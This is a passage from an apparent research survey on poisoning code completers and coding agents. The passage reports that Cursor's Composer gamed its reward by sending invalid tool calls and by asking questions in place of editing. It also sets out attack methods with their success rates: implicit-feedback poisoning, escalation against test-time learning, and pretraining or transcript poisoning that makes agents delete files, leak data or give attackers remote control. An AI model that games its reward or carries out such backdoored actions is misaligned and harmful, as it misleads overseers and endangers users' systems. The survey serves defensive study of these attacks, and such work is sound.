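In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor had extended the method to Composer, its coding agent. An agent's work is harder to score than a single suggestion, because it may read files, run commands and edit several parts of a project before the user reacts. Each cycle has five steps:

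1. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version. Software in the editor records how users respond.
2. Cursor converts these responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. It runs the new version through its test suites to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version, which then generates the data for the next cycle.

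The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor trains on real use mainly because simulating a developer is much harder than simulating the developer's computer.

Cursor measured the benefit for Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users. Agent edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or the margin of error. None of these metrics measures security, and an insecure edit that works could improve the first two.

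### Two flaws in the reward

Twice, Composer learned to earn better rewards without doing better work. Both cases began with a gap in how Cursor turned behaviour into reward.

The first concerned tool calls, the structured commands an agent sends to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so a failed attempt containing one received no penalty, whereas an ordinary failure received a negative reward. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a task has a 20% chance of success. An attempt with valid calls is then worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while an invalid call is worth 0. Composer therefore learned to send invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting examples with invalid calls as negative.

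In the second case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Composer could be penalized for a risky edit but not for a clarifying question, so it began asking questions instead of editing. Nothing in the reward corrected for asking too many questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward. Tab's reward has a similar structure, since showing nothing earns zero, but Cursor wanted Tab to stay silent when unsure.

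Neither case involved an attacker, but both show that a mistake in interpreting users' behaviour can change what the model does, even when every user is honest. An attacker could look for such a mistake, or could supply misleading behaviour to a system that interprets it correctly.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming the reward is harder with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will object. The argument is good when applied to broken tool calls and needless questions, which annoy people. It is much weaker for a web request that doesn't check the server's certificate, because the program runs and the user sees nothing to complain about. The fall in edits was also visible in a statistic covering all of Composer's traffic, which a change confined to one unusual library would hardly move.

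### What an attacker controls

The signals these products collect give an attacker different amounts of control.

| Signal | What the attacker controls | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | The prompt and the label | The answer |
| Accepted or rejected suggestion | The surrounding code and the decision | The suggestion |
| Edit that stays in the codebase | The project and how long the edit survives | The edit |
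| Suggestion that the user modifies | The surrounding code and the corrected text | The first draft |
| Log of the user's own code | All of the text, including comments and file names | Nothing |

An attacker using ratings, accept-or-reject signals or retained edits must first get the model to write the payload, as in *LLM Hypnosis*. That attack relied on conspicuous prompts, but in a code editor the surrounding file serves as the prompt and can look like ordinary code. The model may also write the payload without being steered towards it. A company that screens only for strange prompts would therefore miss some of these attacks.

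Behavioural signals are also easier to produce in bulk than ratings. A developer may accept or reject hundreds of suggestions in a day without seeming unusual, and an attacker who owns the project can keep an edit with no effort. The company learns about these reactions from software on the user's machine, so it has to trust that the reports are genuine.

An attacker has more control when they edit a suggestion. GitHub collects edited suggestions but doesn't specify how it trains on them. If it used the edited text as an example of a good answer, the attacker would be writing that answer, as in the preference attacks that needed the least poisoned data.

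When a company trains a model on logs of its users' code, the users write text that the model may learn to imitate. Grok 4.5's training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which Cursor says the model could use to learn from both existing software and the way developers work with agents. Someone whose project is in such a log has as much control over the text as the owner of a public repository, and the project doesn't need any stars. Only the company can search its logs for poison, so outside researchers can't check them as they can public repositories.

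Souly and colleagues found that poisoning a model takes a nearly constant number of documents, regardless of model size. This finding is more relevant to training on logs than to training on ratings, because models trained on logs learn by imitating text, as theirs did. Their figure of 250 documents, though, was for making models produce gibberish, not insecure code.

### Illustration: a rare API

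An API is the set of functions that a library or online service offers to other programs. The following numbers are invented to show why an attacker's overall share of the data can be misleading.

Suppose a company trains on a million interactions, and an attacker supplies 200 of them, or 0.02%. But all 200 involve one rarely used API that appears in only 300 honest interactions. The attacker therefore supplies 200 of the 500 interactions involving that API, or 40%.

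The honest 60% may not offer much resistance. Take Tab's simplified reward, and suppose the model chooses between an insecure suggestion, with probability *p*, and a secure one. The average push towards the insecure suggestion from one interaction is

*p*(1 − *p*) × (reward for the insecure suggestion − reward for the secure one)

The attacker accepts insecure suggestions and rejects secure ones, so insecure code earns 0.75 and secure code earns −0.25, a difference of 1. A careful user does the reverse, for a difference of −1. A user who accepts any code that works gives both a reward of 0.75, so the difference is zero and, on average, that user has no influence on which one the model prefers.

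The attacker therefore has to outnumber only the users who notice the flaw. In the survey by Lyu and colleagues, 12.3% of respondents said they explicitly checked this kind of suggestion for security problems. If that share applied here and everyone who checked spotted the flaw, about 37 of the 300 honest users would oppose the attacker's 200 interactions.

The calculation leaves out some things that would help the company. All of a model's behaviour depends on the same weights, so careful users of similar, more popular APIs might also teach it to avoid the flaw. Tab's real reward is more complicated than the simplified version. 200 interactions might also be too few to change the model noticeably, even if they make up a large share of the interactions on one topic. None of the poisoning experiments described so far trained a model on implicit feedback, so there is no measured threshold for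 how many interactions an attack would need.

### How well the likely protections would work

Large batches do not necessarily protect a company from this kind of attack. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal from real use is noisy and that they need large batches to make progress. Averaging over a large batch removes random noise, but it does not cancel out an attacker's interactions, because they all push in the same direction. In the illustration, with *p* at 50%, the hostile and careful users together push about 41 units towards the insecure suggestion, while the random variation from the other 263 users comes to about 6 units. Noise from the rest of the batch would add to those 6 units, and a single update might still have little effect on the API. But the attacker can return in the next cycle, five hours later, and a consistent push adds up over many cycles while noise tends to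 cancel out.

The cost of accounts is a modest obstacle to an attacker, because GitHub trains on data from free-plan users and one busy account could produce 200 interactions in a day. Limiting how much each account can contribute on a topic would help, since it would force the attacker to open more accounts and make them look like real developers. However, sellers of fake GitHub stars already run accounts in large numbers.

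Cursor describes testing before release more fully than its other protections. Its main test suite, CursorBench, uses tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions, which are more realistic than those in most public benchmarks. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks, and the instructions are much shorter. Cursor also scores code quality, efficiency and how the agent interacts with its user.

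These tests should catch a model that has become generally worse. But a planted flaw appears only when someone uses the API the attacker chose, and Cursor's engineers may never use it. Even if a test task did use that API, an insecure solution could pass if the test checks only whether the program works. Data errors can also weaken the tests themselves. Grok 4.5's training data accidentally included Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench.

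GitHub evaluates candidate models for Copilot's edit suggestions in three stages. It runs targeted tests, has engineers at GitHub and Microsoft use the model in their daily work, and then compares versions on a small share of real requests. In the last stage, it tracks response time and how often people accept or hide suggestions. Acceptance rates can't reveal a flaw that people readily accept, just as user ratings failed to reveal GPT-4o's sycophancy.

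Another weakness of simulated tests is that a model can sometimes distinguish a fake environment from a real one and then behaves differently, as Federico Cassano said when discussing Composer's training in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. A backdoor doesn't require this ability, but differences between tests and real use make it easier to miss.

Opt-outs protect the users who choose them but do not protect the model from poisoning. An attacker will leave data collection on, and each honest user who turns it off leaves less honest feedback to offset the attacker's. According to Cursor's security page, as quoted in the forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*, more than half of its users had Privacy Mode on. If half of the 300 honest users in the illustration opted out, the attacker's share of the signal would rise from 40% to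 57%. Excluding business customers has a similar effect, and may remove many of the developers whose employers require them to review code carefully.

A company that releases a model every five hours can also withdraw one quickly, but only after someone notices a problem. If a planted flaw went unnoticed for 30 days, Cursor could have released up to 144 versions by then. To return to a clean version, it would have to find out when the flaw entered and give up the improvements made since. A rollback also wouldn't repair any other model trained on the same interactions.

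Some of Cursor's plans could increase its exposure to manipulation. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. Each user would have more influence over a version trained on a smaller group, though a manipulated version would also harm fewer people. Jackson and colleagues also expect agents to work for hours before a user responds. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished result instead of a single edit. If Cursor trains on fewer signals as a result, each one will have more influence on the model.

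### Learning during a conversation

Cursor's loop has a delay of several hours and a test before each release. Some researchers are developing models that learn while they talk to a user, without the delay or the test. In *test-time learning*, the system trains a small adapter on the text it has just received. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a user could exploit this to weaken a model's safety training.

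In their set-up, the model answers each message and then trains the adapter to predict that message better. The adapter carries over from one turn to the next. Its state after turn *t* is

φ*ₜ* = *U*(φ*ₜ₋₁*, *qₜ*)

where *qₜ* is the user's message and *U* is the update. The model's own answers are not training data, so the attacker writes everything the adapter learns from.

Feng and colleagues used 100 conversations of 12 messages each. The first message was harmless, the next ones moved gradually towards a harmful subject, and the last explicitly asked for something harmful. Gradual escalation is a known way to get a model to break its rules and can work even when the weights don't change, so they ran every conversation twice, once with the adapter learning and once with it frozen. The table shows the share of final requests that drew a harmful answer, for a single attempt and for the best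 of ten.

| Model | One answer, frozen | One answer, learning | Ten answers, frozen | Ten answers, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

Learning raised the success rate by 13 percentage points on average for one answer and by about 22 for ten. To test whether the content of the messages caused this, the researchers kept the conversations the same but trained the adapter on other text. Most of the increase disappeared when that text was harmless, on another subject, or both.

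As in *Winter Soldier*, a text's effect depends on the direction in which it pushes the weights. Messages close to the final request push towards a harmful answer to it, and unrelated text mostly doesn't. The effect was also narrow. When the researchers removed the conversation and kept only the trained adapter, Qwen3-8B complied with 8% of the requests that the messages it was trained on had led up to, and 2.1% of other harmful requests. The untrained model complied with 1%.

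A narrow effect is hard to detect by examining the model. Feng and colleagues tried a detector that checks whether a fixed set of harmful answers has become more likely, and it flagged none of the 73 successful attacks on Qwen3-8B. When they applied it to each update separately, it flagged 80% of the attacks but also 81% of ordinary conversations. Screening the messages with a safety classifier worked much better. It flagged all 100 attacks before the final request, on average between the sixth and seventh messages.

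That last result is less reassuring for coding products, because a classifier may not recognise a request to use an ordinary library insecurely as harmful. However, two other styles of attack that avoided openly harmful requests did not consistently benefit from the learning. The harm in the study is also limited to the attacker's own conversation, because the system discards the adapter when the session ends. A coding product that kept such updates and shared them between users would expose everyone, but the researchers did not test one.

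### A theoretical limit

Cursor's loop is an example of *continual learning*, in which a model trains on a series of datasets as they arrive. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked when a model of this kind can still be guaranteed to learn correctly while someone poisons some of the datasets. They studied a common approach in which each update balances the new data against the previous model:

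new weights = the *w* that minimises [ loss on the new data + ½‖*w* − previous weights‖² ]

The defender chooses the weight of the second term in each direction. A heavy weight keeps the model close to its earlier state, which limits the damage from poisoned data but also slows learning from honest feedback.

Whether a model can recover from poisoning depends on how often the attacker poisons the data, how large each change is, and whether the changes consistently push in one direction or average out to zero. If the attacker poisons only a fixed number of datasets, however severely, a defence can guarantee that the model recovers. Hu and Duan designed one that compares consecutive updates to work out which dataset caused a suspicious jump. Frequent changes can also be handled if they are small and average out to zero.

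No defence of this type can guarantee success against an attacker who poisons a constant share of the datasets and always pushes in the same direction, even if each change is small, because the defender can't reliably tell the poison from a real change in the data. The attacker in the rare-API illustration fits this description if they return in every cycle. To the defender, 200 people who prefer a certain way of calling an API look much like a new trend among programmers.

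The theorem shows that, for some problems, limiting how far each update moves the weights cannot guarantee a defence in the worst case. It does not show that every attack succeeds, and a company can also use other defences, such as inspecting its data or comparing accounts. Hu and Duan assume an attacker who knows the current model and can alter the incoming data directly, which is much more power than an ordinary user has. The attacks they analyse aim to make the model worse overall, and their method for spotting suspicious jumps could easily miss the smaller change that a backdoor makes.

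### Whether anyone has tried it

Neither Cursor's accounts of Tab and Composer nor GitHub's announcements of its data policy describe a real attack through user behaviour. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Companies are unlikely to disclose an attack in posts that promote a product or explain its terms, and they might mistake a successful attack for genuine positive feedback from a few hundred users. Outside researchers can't settle the question because they can't access the interaction logs or the successive versions of the weights.

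## 2026: poisoned agents that run commands

A poisoned code completer does no harm until a developer accepts its suggestion, someone runs the finished program and an attacker finds a copy to exploit. A reviewer or scanner can stop the attack before then. A coding agent skips most of these steps. The model sends a tool call to its *harness*, the software that connects it to the user's computer, and the harness runs the command with the agent's permissions, which are often the same as the user's. A malicious command can therefore do damage during the task.

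Many harnesses request approval before running a command, but users rarely refuse. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests and start a quarter of interactive sessions with the requests turned off. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is partly justified. But when Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command in a study of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated check.

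A command also gives the attacker more freedom than a flaw in code does. It can download a script from the attacker's server and run it, and the attacker can rewrite that script at any time without changing the model again.

Researchers with a lot of access had planted behaviour of this kind by 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises an attack called BadAgent, which succeeded more than 85% of the time with at most 500 malicious examples. But in the main experiments, those examples made up half of the fine-tuning data for each task.

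### An attacker who can only publish text

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested a much weaker attacker, who can only add documents to the pretraining corpus. This attacker doesn't know the model's design, its tokeniser, the rest of the data, or the instructions and chat format that the finished agent will use. The researchers assume only that the documents reach the corpus, land at random positions and make up at most 0.1% of it. The attacker wants the agent to download and run a script whenever the trigger appears, and to behave normally otherwise.

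The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, the web corpus that contained the Nepenthes page. At the main poison rate of 0.1%, about 100 million of those tokens were poison.

They then turned each model into an agent that answers a plain-language request with a terminal command. All the data for this was clean:

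- supervised fine-tuning on about 135,000 examples, half of them about using a terminal, plus 15,000 safe answers from a safety dataset
- DPO on about 9,400 safety comparisons
- reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks with checkable answers

They repeated the whole process three times for each version of the attack at the main rate, with different random seeds.

### Stating a rule instead of demonstrating it

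Hu and colleagues wrote two kinds of poison. *Demonstrated* poison consists of fake conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. *Stated* poison consists of ordinary-looking technical documents, such as changelogs and forum answers, with a passing mention that the trigger calls for the command.

Stated poison worked far better than demonstrated poison. In the finished 4-billion-parameter agents, it succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with one type of trigger and 10.5% with another, compared with 3.2% and 0.0% for demonstrated poison.

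Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach the model a way of responding to users, which clean post-training replaces. In their account, documents that state the rule teach it something more like a fact about the world. Post-training teaches the model to use a terminal but never contradicts that fact, so the agent can still act on it. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments don't test it directly.

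The finding also limits what we can conclude about agents from earlier experiments. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used imitation chat transcripts to plant a gibberish backdoor that survived post-training, but similar documents almost completely failed to plant a command. The poison that worked better is also harder for developers to find when they filter data, because it contains no chat formatting to search for.

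### Ordinary and rare triggers

One trigger was a short string of unusual characters that rarely appears in normal text. To use it, the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The other was a family of file paths containing a company's name, in this case Anthropic. People at that company would type such paths in their normal work, so the attacker needs no access to anything the agent reads. Schuster and colleagues used module names and copyright notices in a similar way in 2020.

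The table shows results, averaged over three runs, for stated poison at a rate of 0.1% after all the clean post-training.

| Parameters | Ordinary path, at least one hit in 32 attempts | Ordinary path, single attempt | Rare string, at least one hit in 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
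| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The models had learned a general pattern rather than a list of paths. After fine-tuning, the success rate was 92.0% for paths that never appeared in the poison and 92.2% for paths that did.

The researchers tested the two triggers on different requests, which probably explains part of the gap between them. The prompts with a file path were requests to set something up, where downloading and running a script is a natural step. The prompts with the rare string were requests for unrelated tasks, such as checking files or logs, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing. To produce the payload on these tasks, an agent has to depart much further from the request.

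The tests also leave some doubt about how selective the ordinary trigger is. Clean models never produced the malicious command. Poisoned agents never produced it on a standard set of terminal tasks, and produced it in at most 0.06% of responses when the researchers removed the rare string from its prompts. But these controls did not include the same setup requests with another company's name in the path, so the agent may have learned to attack only one company's users, or it may have partly learned to run the script whenever someone asks for a setup.

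Success grew with model size for both triggers. All three models trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, so the amount of data can't explain the trend. But individual runs varied widely. With the ordinary path, the 1.7-billion-parameter agents ranged from 24% to 84%, and one of the smallest agents reached 31%. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but that is a long extrapolation from models of at most 4 billion parameters. Keeping the poison at 0.1% of a frontier corpus would also take billions of tokens.

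Poisoning did not noticeably reduce performance. On general benchmarks after pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean model 58.3%. In the finished poisoned agents, 11.5% of commands exactly matched the reference answer, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent.

Testing the pretrained model would not have reliably found the backdoor either. Before post-training, the ordinary trigger worked on an average of 30% of prompts in the largest model, and on only about 1% in one run. The developer's own clean fine-tuning then taught the model the agent's format, which raised the average to 92%.

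### One hit in 32 attempts

In the headline figures, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 responses contains the malicious command. Hu and colleagues argue that this measure suits a deployed agent, which may meet the trigger many times while the attacker needs only one success. For a single encounter, the largest model's success rates are 50.9% with the ordinary path and 1.8% with the rare string.

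Repeating the same request helps the attacker less than one might expect. If every rare-string prompt had a 1.8% chance of success on each attempt, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%

The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of prompts. An attacker would do better to reach many different requests than to wait for one user to repeat a request.

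The researchers scored the text of each response and didn't run the commands. A language model checked a sample from the agents trained on stated poison and judged that 98.5% of the malicious commands with the ordinary trigger and 93.7% of those with the rare string would have worked. The agents answered in a single turn. A real coding agent takes many steps, which gives the trigger more chances to appear and a user or monitor more chances to notice something wrong.

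### Gibberish and commands compared

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size they tested produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues tested how little poison it takes to make a model run a command. They lowered the poisoning rate for the 4-billion-parameter model, using stated poison and the rare string, and trained one model at each rate.

| Poisoned documents | Poison rate | At least one hit in 32 attempts | Single attempt |
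|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The model with 2,500 documents did slightly better than the one with 50,000, by about six prompts out of 1,000, which the researchers attribute to chance. With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes and both triggers.

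This study used ten times as many poisoned documents as the gibberish study but about the same amount of poisoned text, because its documents were much shorter. Its 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or about 500,000 tokens (200 each), while the 250 gibberish documents contained about 420,000. That much text was enough to make a model produce gibberish reliably, but it produced a malicious command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

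Much of that gap probably comes from what the model has to do. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish without any post-training, whereas a malicious command must be correct, appear in a chat format that the poison never used, and survive three rounds of clean training. In its summary of the gibberish study, Anthropic notes that earlier work had found backdoored code harder to plant.

A command could still need a near-constant number of poisoned documents, just a much larger one. Some additional runs used smaller models and smaller corpora. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack reached 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, compared with 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. That suggests the poisoned share of the corpus matters, but the smallest model had the highest share and reached only 0.6%. These results can't settle the question,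 because each figure comes from one run and runs with identical settings differed greatly.

Needing half a million documents instead of 250 makes the attack much less practical. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments on random web pages, an attacker would need nearly 400 million attempts instead of 190,000. Attackers could avoid comment sections by publishing on their own websites, but their documents would still have to pass the filters.

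The payload in these experiments was also a fixed string, which the model could memorise. Hu and colleagues leave open whether pretraining poison could teach a coding agent to insert subtle vulnerabilities fitted to each codebase, which would require the model to understand the program and write a different flaw each time. Some insecure code is closer to a fixed string. For example, the request that skips the certificate check differs from a safe one by a single argument. Such payloads may be easier to plant than tailored flaws, but the study tested neither.

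### Poisoned transcripts

Attackers who can reach an agent's fine-tuning data need far fewer examples. Developers often fine-tune agents on transcripts of earlier tasks, which record what an agent saw and did at each step. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned transcripts of an agent that handles requests for an online shop, to make it send customers' data to an outside server when a trigger appeared. The rest of the training set was about 4,000 clean transcripts.

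The attack's success rate jumped between 80 and 100 poisoned transcripts. The attack never worked with 40, worked about 1% of the time with 80, and worked 97.1% of the time with 100, which was 2.5% of the data. When 5% of the data was poisoned, it worked 47% of the time in a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

An attacker can also poison an agent without supplying the transcripts. Many developers record a strong "teacher" model browsing websites and using tools, then train a smaller model on the recordings. In another experiment, the attacker controlled only a web page or tool that the teacher encountered, and hid instructions there. When the teacher followed them, the recording became a training example for the smaller model. After training, the same hidden text made the smaller model leak data in 100% of shop tasks and 92%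 of web tasks, compared with 17% and 41% as an ordinary prompt injection. The poisoned examples made up 5% of the shop data and 2.3% of the web data. This route is more realistic for an outsider than editing a company's dataset, though the attacker still has to control something the teacher visits often enough.

Boisvert and colleagues also found that a trigger can be too unusual to work well. At a 5% poison rate, a natural-language trigger succeeded 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a random-looking trigger of similar length. Earlier experiments had favoured rare triggers because clean data contains few counterexamples to them. However, the random-looking trigger was a sequence of 100 tokens, which is much harder to learn than a short odd phrase.

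### Kerkoporta

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) applies transcript poisoning to coding agents that reason before they act. The attacker controls all the fine-tuning data and the training method, then publishes the altered model for others to download. This is model poisoning, and the attacker has the same access as in *Poison with Style*. The attacker can't choose who uses the published model or in which harness.

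Syros and colleagues started with about 2,400 transcripts in which a large Qwen model had correctly solved coding tasks. They added poisoned versions in which a file's name or contents included a trigger and the agent responded with a malicious tool call. They paired each poisoned transcript with a matching clean one so that the model would learn to respond to the trigger and not to its surroundings. The good examples from 2020 had the same purpose.

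The paper reports poison rates of 25% and 50% relative to the original clean transcripts, or about 17% and 25% of all the training data. The table shows how often the finished agents carried out the attack in five open-source repositories that were not in the training data.

| Payload | 4B model, 25% | 4B model, 50% | 9B model, 25% | 9B model, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the project's files | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
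| Leak the user's commands | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Give the attacker remote control | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

On unused tasks from the same collection as the training data, the attack succeeded 86% to 100% of the time even at the lower poisoning rate. The higher rate mainly helped the behaviour carry over to unfamiliar projects. This may explain why Boisvert and colleagues needed so much less poisoned data, because their test tasks closely resembled the training tasks. Syros and colleagues did not test rates below 25%, so the minimum for a coding agent is unknown. Without the trigger, the agents produced the payload 5% of the time in one of the 12 conditions and never in the other 11.

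The attack depended on the model's written reasoning. The poisoned transcripts included remarks by the agent noting the trigger and what it was about to do. Without these remarks, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero in the larger one. A user who reads the reasoning could therefore catch this version of the attack, although the agent's final reply mentions only the task.

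Poisoning initially lowered the agents' performance. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the smaller model's score fell from 42.9% to 38.1%. A short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised it to 40.9%, while the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 94.8% to 96.2%. On a benchmark of terminal tasks, the same model scored 35.6% after this training, compared with 31.0% for the original model. The original had not received the extra training, so the comparison shows what a victim would see but doesn't establish that poisoning leaves performance unharmed.

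The larger model recovered less than the paper's summary implies. Its score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and was still 47.3% after reinforcement learning. It comes close to its original score only if we exclude the tasks where it ran out of time.

The researchers wrote the transcripts for Claude Code, but the backdoor also worked in other harnesses. In Claude Code, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the smaller model and 91% with the larger one. Those rates fell to 74% and 77% in Pi, an open-source harness, and to 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex, which represents commands differently. In a separate experiment, the researchers limited the attack to Claude Code by making it depend on a tool that only Claude Code offers. The larger model carried out the attack 95% of the time when the tool was available, but never in Pi or when the tool was missing, even with the trigger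 present. A security team that tested this model in a different harness from the one its developers use would have missed the backdoor.

Attackers can also target a model's reasoning without poisoning the model. In *AKRASIA*, Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026) report average attack success of up to 99.34% on code models that reason before answering. Their attacker tampers with the user's prompt and leaves the training data and weights unchanged.

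### What clean training leaves behind

Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks did little to remove backdoors in any of these experiments. In Boisvert and colleagues' experiment, the backdoor's success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6% after three passes over 200 clean tasks. In the largest agents trained by Hu and colleagues, it went from 91.3% to 92.7% with the ordinary trigger. The explanation suggested for *Sleeper Agents* fits here too, since the trigger doesn't appear during this training and nothing penalises the payload.

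The effect of supervised fine-tuning is less predictable. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models on thousands of clean examples, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that clean fine-tuning weakened the attack much more in software-engineering agents, cutting its success rate from 100% to 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning then left these rates almost unchanged, at 20% and 8%. The studies used different tasks and training settings, so the cause of the gap is unclear. If an attacker can put the trigger where the agent will read it, even a 7% success rate is a serious risk for an agent that handles thousands of tasks.

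An attacker with access to a model's finished weights can add a backdoor without poisoning data or retraining the model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that changes fewer than ten of a model's neurons so that an agent runs a command the attacker chose when a trigger appears. Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use Lazarus.

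## 2020–2026: detecting, tracing and removing poison

A company that gathers its own training data can search it for poison before training. Someone who downloads a model usually has only the weights, and a customer who uses one online can only send prompts and read the answers. After an attack is discovered, investigators also have an example of the bad output. Researchers have built defences for each of these situations, but most defences work only if the defender already knows something about the payload.

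### Searching the training data

Two of the older methods examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers into which it converts text as it reads a file. If poisoned files teach the model an unusual rule, their activations might differ from those of clean files. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, runs each file through it and compares the activations.

*Activation clustering* takes the activations from the model's last layer, compresses them to a few dimensions and sorts the files into two groups, one of which it treats as poison. The *spectral signatures* method finds the direction in which the activations vary most and discards the files that lie furthest along it. Each file *x* gets the score

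score(*x*) = ( (*R*(*x*) − μ) · *v* )²

where *R*(*x*) is the file's activations, μ is the average over all files and *v* is the direction of greatest variation.

The researchers who first attacked code completers, in 2020, tested both methods on their own poison. They calibrated each method with files known to be poisoned, which gave the defender an unrealistic advantage. The table shows the range of results across eight attacks.

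| Method | Clean files wrongly flagged | Poisoned files found |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 34–88% | 73–100% |
| Spectral signatures | 18–90% | 39–100% |

Both methods would have discarded much of the legitimate code, and would often have kept some of the poison. In six of the eight attacks, spectral signatures flagged a larger share of the clean files than of the poisoned ones, which is worse than choosing at random. The method did better than random only in two SSLv3 attacks on Pythia.

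A likely reason is that a poisoned file is an ordinary program with a few lines changed, and ordinary programs differ from one another by much more than that. Improta points out that activations for code are more varied than those for images, so the effect of poison may not lie along a single direction. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with natural backdoors, where the activations for files containing an accidental trigger were thoroughly mixed with those for clean files.

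The 2020 team also considered simpler checks. Dropping unusually large repositories would have removed about 42% of the lines of code in the corpus. A tool for detecting copied code failed to distinguish the poison from other files. It matched an average of 42 lines between the poison and the targeted project's files, but 46 between random files and the same project. The team expected better results from searching the corpus for a project's distinctive names and comments. But someone would have to do this separately for every project, and a model's developer doesn't know the distinctive features of private ones.

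In 2025, Improta tested the detectors on a harder case, the triggerless poison described earlier, which replaces secure code with insecure code. Improta trained three small code generators on 1,200 examples, with poison rates from 0% to 20%, and scored each detector by F1. This score combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples the detector finds, and a perfect detector scores 1. Spectral signatures reached at most 0.34 and activation clustering at most 0.40, both at a poison rate of 20%. When the data contained no poison, one version of activation clustering flagged 61% of it.

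The static analyser Semgrep did best.

| Poison rate | Poisoned examples found | Clean examples wrongly flagged | Share of flagged examples that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none to find | 91 of 1,200 | 0% |
| 5% | 35 of 60 | 80 of 1,140 | 30% |
| 10% | 73 of 120 | 62 of 1,080 | 54% |
| 20% | 149 of 240 | 38 of 960 | 80% |

Semgrep found about 60% of the poison at every poisoning rate. The last column rises mostly because there was more poison to find. False alarms also fell faster than the number of clean examples, which suggests many false alarms came from the secure code the poison replaced. If so, such a filter tends to discard the examples that teach a model to handle security-sensitive tasks properly.

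Disguised poison is harder to find. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors on poisoned files from eight published attacks. All the files contained the same flaw in how a program builds web pages. The static analyser CodeQL missed every poisoned file from four of the attacks and about half or more from the other four. A language model that judged the files missed 62% to 89% of the poison, and two clustering methods missed 55% to 91%.

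### Illustration: false alarms in a large corpus

Even an excellent filter produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose a corpus contains eight million clean files and 250 poisoned ones. Suppose too that a filter catches all the poison and wrongly flags just 1% of the clean files, which is far better than any detector above. It then flags 80,000 clean files, and the poisoned share of everything it flags is

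250 / (250 + 80,000) ≈ 0.3%

A reviewer who spent one minute on each flagged file would need more than 1,300 hours. Semgrep's false-alarm rate on Improta's clean data was 7.6%, and at that rate the number of clean files flagged would rise to about 607,000.

The company could discard every flagged file without reading it and lose only 1% of its data. A filter with many false alarms can therefore still be useful for cleaning a corpus, though the discarded files may be mainly security-related code. It is much less useful for finding out whether anyone has attacked the corpus, because a corpus without poison would also produce 80,000 alarms.

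### Scanning a finished model

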